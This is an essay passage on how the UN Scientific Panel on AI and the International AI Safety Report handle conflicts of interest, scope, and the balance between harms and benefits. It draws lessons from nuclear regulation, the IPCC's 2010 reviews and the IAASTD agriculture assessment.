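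The experts also have interests. Resolution 79/325 requires the Panel's members to declare theirs, but the Preliminary Report contains no declarations. It lists donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) and states that members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. A member can keep that promise and still overrate an employer's product. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel has not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence.

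For example, the triage figure comes from a comparison in which a product from Sber came out ahead. The Russian state owns a majority of Sber, and according to Ukraine's objection, the Russian member manages a state-owned bank. Nothing suggests that this member proposed the figure, but readers cannot rule it out. They would have the same doubt if a member who worked for Google had supplied the figure for AlphaFold.

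The Panel could remove most of this doubt by publishing the declarations and recording who drafted each section. Members should also stand aside from passages about products in which they or their employers have a stake. This has a drawback, because the people closest to a system often know its limits best. Someone from AIRI, for example, could have told the Panel at once that the test had only 30 cases. Members with a stake could still submit written corrections, as outside reviewers do, while colleagues without a stake decide which figures to include.

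## Keeping the assessment of harm apart from the promotion of a technology

Rules on declarations and recusal deal with the interests of individual experts. Governments can also make one body responsible for estimating a technology's harms and another for promoting it. A similar division for AI might settle the dispute over scope without deciding which side is right. The Safety Report would cover only risks, the UN Panel would cover benefits as well, and readers would consult both. Older bodies dealing with nuclear power, the climate and farming have tried versions of this, with mixed results.

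### Nuclear power and radiation

In 1954 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two conflicting jobs: to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations, and to license those stations and protect the public from them. By the early 1970s critics thought the AEC was putting the first job ahead of the second. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a damaged reactor from melting, some of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted its assumptions. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its licensing and safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its development work to a separate agency.

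The history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is good evidence that a promoter should not police itself. It is weaker evidence about what a scientific report should contain, because the AEC's fault lay in how it made decisions. Congress also later brought benefits back into the regulator's mission. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy to society.

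The United Nations has a closer parallel. In 1955, amid worldwide concern about fallout from bomb tests, the General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Under its statute, the agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It also writes safety standards, so it has both of the AEC's jobs. UNSCEAR only estimates how much radiation people receive and how it affects them, and the IAEA uses those estimates in its standards.

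UNSCEAR loses little by ignoring benefits, because a given dose of radiation does the same damage whatever the reason for it. Radiotherapy can cause one cancer while treating another, but a doctor weighs the benefit against the harm for each patient, so UNSCEAR doesn't need to. AI has no equivalent of a dose. A committee that counted only the attacks made possible by AI that finds software flaws would misjudge the size of the risk, because the same AI helps defenders fix those flaws. There would also be no equivalent of the doctor to correct the committee's error.

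The analogy also fails because nobody has asked the UN Panel to promote AI. Assessing opportunities is different from enlarging them, just as an economist can measure what farmers gain from fertiliser without selling it. The General Assembly gave the promotional work to the Global Dialogue, an arrangement that on paper resembles the split between UNSCEAR and the IAEA. Governments were also wary of the UN's own agencies, which Tony Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article are fighting over AI mandates as donor money shrinks. Governments therefore limited the UN's role to administrative help and would not leave the secretariat to the UN's technology office alone.

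By this test, the Safety Report is arguably closer to a promoter than the Panel is. The UK AI Security Institute, which helps to run the report's secretariat, is part of the government department that is also responsible for getting British businesses to use AI. Nothing suggests that this has softened the report, and Bengio has the final say over its text. But for keeping promotion apart from the assessment of harm, who runs the secretariat is a bigger concern than a chapter on benefits.

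### What the IPCC left out of a summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) only assesses and has no technology to promote, but it still ran into trouble in 2010. That January, journalists reported two errors in its 2007 assessment, which said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 and that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure for the Netherlands is 26%, with another 29% at risk from river floods. After a resolution in the Dutch parliament, the environment minister asked the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) to investigate. PBL had supplied the faulty text about Dutch land and had once hosted one of the IPCC's support units, so it was not a complete outsider.

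PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) examines 32 statements about regional impacts from the IPCC's highest-level summary, four for each of eight regions. Researchers traced each statement back through the chapters to the studies behind it, and questioned the IPCC's authors where the trail was unclear. They found no significant errors. One statement contained a minor mistake, giving the number of Africans whom climate change would expose to greater water stress by 2020 as 75 to 250 million instead of 90 to 220 million.

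The researchers could not properly trace information in seven of the statements. The worst was a warning that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. PBL followed it to a Moroccan government document, which predicted a fall of 50% in dry years and 10% in normal ones, and from there to a study that nobody could find. The IPCC's authors had added the sentence after the last round of expert review. One of the underlying chapters misreported a predicted 50–60% fall in extreme winds and turbulence as a fall in the productivity of fisheries.

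The more interesting criticism was that the summary left out benefits of climate change. The chapter on Australia and New Zealand listed six key risks and four key benefits, while the summary table showed many risks and one benefit, an early gain for farming in New Zealand. The table included African crops whose yields would probably fall but none whose yields would probably rise. Forests in northern Asia were likely to become more productive, but the summaries omitted this, partly because confidence in it was only medium. The summary also gave little sense of proportion. Even without climate change, 1.5 to 2 billion more people would be living in places short of water by 2025 than in 1995, mainly because of population growth.

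Martin Parry, who had co-chaired the group responsible, told PBL that the selection was deliberate. He argued that people have arranged their lives around the present climate, so most changes harm them in some way. He added that people tend to take advantage of good changes without help from governments, which are experienced in protecting people from bad ones. Defenders of a risk-only report on AI use the same reasoning to leave the benefits to the market.

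PBL accepted much of it, and called a focus on risks appropriate and even necessary, as in public health. But it objected that the IPCC had not told readers it was focusing on risks. PBL's researchers admitted that they had thought the summary alarmist until its authors explained the approach. Because these researchers were specialists at an agency whose staff had contributed to IPCC reports, they are better evidence than the Oregon students that readers misjudge a list of harms.

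They thought leaving out the good effects pre-empted policymakers' decisions, though they did not want anyone to subtract the good effects from the bad ones. For the next assessment, they proposed two sections in the summary. One would give the full range of projected effects, including positive ones and the influence of factors other than climate. The other would describe the most important negative effects, including unlikely ones with severe consequences.

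The IPCC responded selectively to the review. On 5 July 2010 it announced that the review had confirmed its core conclusions and promised to pay close attention to the recommendations, but its press release did not mention the criticism of emphasis (IPCC, 2010). It also told editors that the review had found a small number of minor errors, although the reviewers had classed the mistake about fisheries as major.

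The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, was meanwhile reviewing the IPCC's procedures at the request of the UN and the IPCC. Its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), traced both the errors and the stress on negative impacts partly to the way IPCC authors had expressed uncertainty. They had claimed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them, and had made others too vague to refute. One example was the sentence about African yields. The Council's committee noted that a person could argue the sentence was certain to be true because it included the words "up to". The committee wanted authors to describe how much evidence they had and how far it agreed, and to attach probabilities only to well-defined outcomes. That October, according to IISD's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010), the IPCC adopted decisions on uncertainty, on the use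 of "grey literature" (work outside peer-reviewed journals) and on correcting errors.

These reforms were useful, but they address overstated harms better than missing benefits. An author can grade every statement correctly and still select only the negative ones. The IPCC's mandate and chapters covered both harmful and beneficial impacts, yet most of the benefits were left out of the summary. A mandate to cover both therefore does not ensure that readers of the summary will learn about both. The UN Panel shows a similar tendency, as its public message has been mostly about danger. By contrast, the Safety Report meets PBL's first request, because Bengio and colleagues say openly that they focus on risks. It does not include the section PBL also requested, which would give the full picture.

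Climate change is a poor comparison for AI's benefits because it is a side effect that nobody buys. Those benefits correspond instead to the electricity, heating and transport that people get from burning fuel. The IPCC covers these in a separate volume on reducing emissions, which has different authors and counts losing these benefits as a cost of acting. In the 2007 assessment, as the InterAcademy Council quotes it, that volume put the cost of stabilising greenhouse gases at between 3% of world output in 2030 and a small gain. The Safety Report could count forgone benefits too, by reporting in its long chapter on managing risks what people who use AI lose because of each safeguard.

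### The companies that left the crop assessment

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) did not keep the assessment of harm apart from the promotion of technology. It brought governments, scientists, companies and other interested groups into one assessment of how farming research could reduce hunger and poverty. More than 400 scientists contributed before the final meeting in Johannesburg in April 2008. *Food Fight*, an academic retrospective, concludes that "almost everything that could go wrong did."

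Monsanto and Syngenta, two of the largest sellers of genetically modified (GM) seeds, withdrew a few months before that meeting. Adam (2008) reports in the Guardian that the chemical company BASF also withdrew, and that the companies resigned after a draft highlighted the risks of GM crops and suggested that the crops could cause problems for developing countries.

CropLife, the industry's association, described the withdrawal as "a most reluctant decision". Its head, Howard Minigh, complained that the draft did not adequately reflect the role of modern science and technology, particularly the industry's own. Deborah Keith of Syngenta, who had been one of five people writing the synthesis on biotechnology, wrote in *New Scientist* that the draft made claims without evidence and failed to acknowledge how strictly regulators test GM crops.

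Angelika Hilbeck of ETH Zurich, another of the five, gives a different account in *The row over the IAASTD report*. She writes that the companies had more than three years to supply any missing evidence, and that Keith avoided discussion and did not deliver the drafts she had promised. In her view, the companies' real objection was to a sober account of what GM crops had achieved. By the industry's own figures, four countries grew 90% of them and six grew 98%. When CropLife cited a new project on drought-resistant maize as proof of the technology's potential, Hilbeck answered that she had seen a similar project for insect-resistant maize in East Africa, and that ten years later everyone was still waiting.

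Hilbeck was defending her own work, and part of her case is political. She argues that decades of rising harvests have not ended hunger. That is true, but better seeds might still help. *Deserting the hungry?* (2008), an editorial in *Nature*, gave the most detached verdict, which was that the companies were wrong to leave. It pointed out that most agricultural scientists already agreed that biotechnology could not reduce hunger by itself. But Adam reports that the journal also found the draft chapter on biotechnology over-cautious and unbalanced.

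Much of this quarrel was about whether to credit a technology with what it might do. The companies wanted the assessment to recognise opportunities, while Hilbeck would recognise only benefits that farmers had already received. The same quarrel will arise in an assessment of AI over drug discovery or economic growth. Some of it can be avoided by reporting opportunities separately from existing benefits and stating the conditions under which the opportunities would become benefits.

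IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary* lists 58 governments that approved the summary and three, Australia, Canada and the United States, that did not fully approve it. The three governments' objections, printed in *Reservations on Executive Summary*, are milder than the companies' and do not single out GM crops. Australia could not agree with all the "assertions and options". Canada wanted "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis" of some of them. The United States had "specific and substantive concerns" about every report, and also disputed sentences on trade and intellectual property. All three still called the work a useful or important contribution.

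Commercial interest does not fully explain which countries held back from approving the summary. Brazil, one of the main growers of GM soybeans, approved it. So did China, although it joined the United States in recording that one section was not "balanced and comprehensive".

When Syngenta walked out of IAASTD, the assessment lost one of the five people writing its synthesis on biotechnology, and the departure became news. This supports the Safety Report's practice of letting companies review drafts but not write them, since if a reviewing company leaves, the experts lose only its comments. The UN Panel is more exposed to this kind of loss because some of its members work for technology companies.

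Yet IAASTD differed from both AI assessments in ways that made trouble more likely. It covered all of agriculture, set out policy options, and asked governments to approve its summary. The UN Panel's members decide their own text, so no government can refuse to sign it. But AI assessors need companies' cooperation more than IAASTD did. Independent scientists can plant a GM crop and measure its yield, but they usually cannot examine an unreleased model or see how customers use a released one. A walkout by AI developers would deprive the assessors of evidence as well as embarrass the organisers.

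### How the two AI assessments divide the work

Neither AI assessment has a duty to promote AI, so the present arrangement separates two assessors rather than separating assessment from promotion. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues justified their narrower scope partly by saying that bodies such as the UN Panel cover the rest, which is reasonable if the Panel does so.

| Subject | Safety Report, 2026 | Preliminary Report |
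| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Sections of their own | Covered more briefly |
| Ways of managing risks | About 50 pages | Part of a 2.5-page domain |
| Environmental effects | Dropped | Covered briefly |
| Concentration of power in a few companies and countries | Section on market concentration dropped | Among the main findings |
| Privacy and copyright | Dropped | Not in the executive summary |
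| Gains from AI built for one task | Outside its scope | About 2 pages |
| Gains from general-purpose AI | Two sentences in the executive summary | A few studies of office work and coding |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has taken up some of the topics the Safety Report dropped, including the environment and market concentration. But the Panel's executive summary mentions neither privacy nor copyright, and nobody assigned it those subjects. When one body drops a topic because another body exists, and the other chooses its topics by what seems most pressing, both can miss a steady and familiar harm. There is a similar problem with military uses, which the Panel is not allowed to cover and the first two editions of the Safety Report left to others.

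The largest gap is in the evidence on benefits. The Panel's best evidence of gains comes from task-specific AI, so a minister who reads both reports to weigh benefits against risks will be comparing the achievements of medical software with the dangers of chatbots and agents. Careful work on what general-purpose AI does for ordinary users would fall within the Panel's mandate and do more to complete the Safety Report than another account of cyberattacks.

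The Panel's work overlaps most with the Safety Report where the Safety Report is strongest. Its first thematic brief covered the loss of human control, and Bengio's other team had already written a section on that subject for the Safety Report. Duplication can be useful, because a conclusion is more credible when a second group reaches it independently. But these two groups are only partly independent, since they share Bengio, some other scientists and much of the research they review. Where the Panel relies on the Safety Report for a claim, its agreement does not make the claim more credible.

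The overlap does have a political use, because a government that had no part in the Safety Report may take a warning about AI agents more seriously from a body that the General Assembly created. A Panel that wrote only about benefits and referred readers elsewhere for the dangers would be failing such a government.

The Safety Report explains eight risks and how to manage them in some detail, but includes almost nothing about how AI has helped people. The Preliminary Report gives some idea of both benefits and dangers, with more about dangers, but has little practical detail on safeguards. The Safety Report therefore leaves a more lopsided impression of AI, though it better prepares readers to deal with any particular danger. These shortcomings would not matter much if people read both reports, but busy officials often will not, and nothing in the present arrangement requires them to.

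### One report with separate chapters

The obvious alternative is a single assessment with separate chapters on harms and gains, each written by different experts. PBL's proposal for two sections in the IPCC's summary is similar. A single assessment would show every reader both sides, could use one set of rules on evidence, and would prevent privacy from being left out because each group assumed another was covering it.

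A combined assessment would also let a dispute over one chapter damage the others. Biotechnology was one theme among many in IAASTD, but the row over it overshadowed the rest. A single AI assessment could similarly lose the support of companies over its chapter on risks, or the trust of safety researchers over its chapter on gains. With two reports, one can survive if the other loses its funding or supporters. This matters in practice because the United States opposes the Panel and the Safety Report's secretariat has no permanent home.

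A merged assessment would probably also take longer to produce, because it would cover a wider subject and involve more governments. That matters because a three-year-old account of AI is of little use. Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of reports, and the UN's biodiversity panel takes about three. Much of that time goes on reviews and on getting governments to agree. The two AI bodies publish yearly because their teams are smaller and governments do not approve the text line by line.

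Two reports that refer to each other thoroughly would have most of the advantages of a combined report, with much smaller drawbacks. Each could print the same page near the front, listing the main subjects and stating which report covers each one, which covers it better if both do, and which subjects neither covers. Governments could then commission work on the subjects that are missing. Each executive summary could also include a short paragraph from the other. A minister who opened only the Safety Report would then still read about a few measured gains, with their sources and limits, and one who opened only the Panel's report would learn which safeguards have evidence behind them.

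Bengio is well placed to arrange this, because he can speak for one body and help to lead the other. But he would be a weak judge of whether the division works, since he would be assessing his own work in both bodies. Governments could ask somebody else to check, as the Dutch government did with the IPCC. PBL's method would suit the task. Reviewers would trace the main statements in each summary to their sources and record what the summaries omitted from the chapters.
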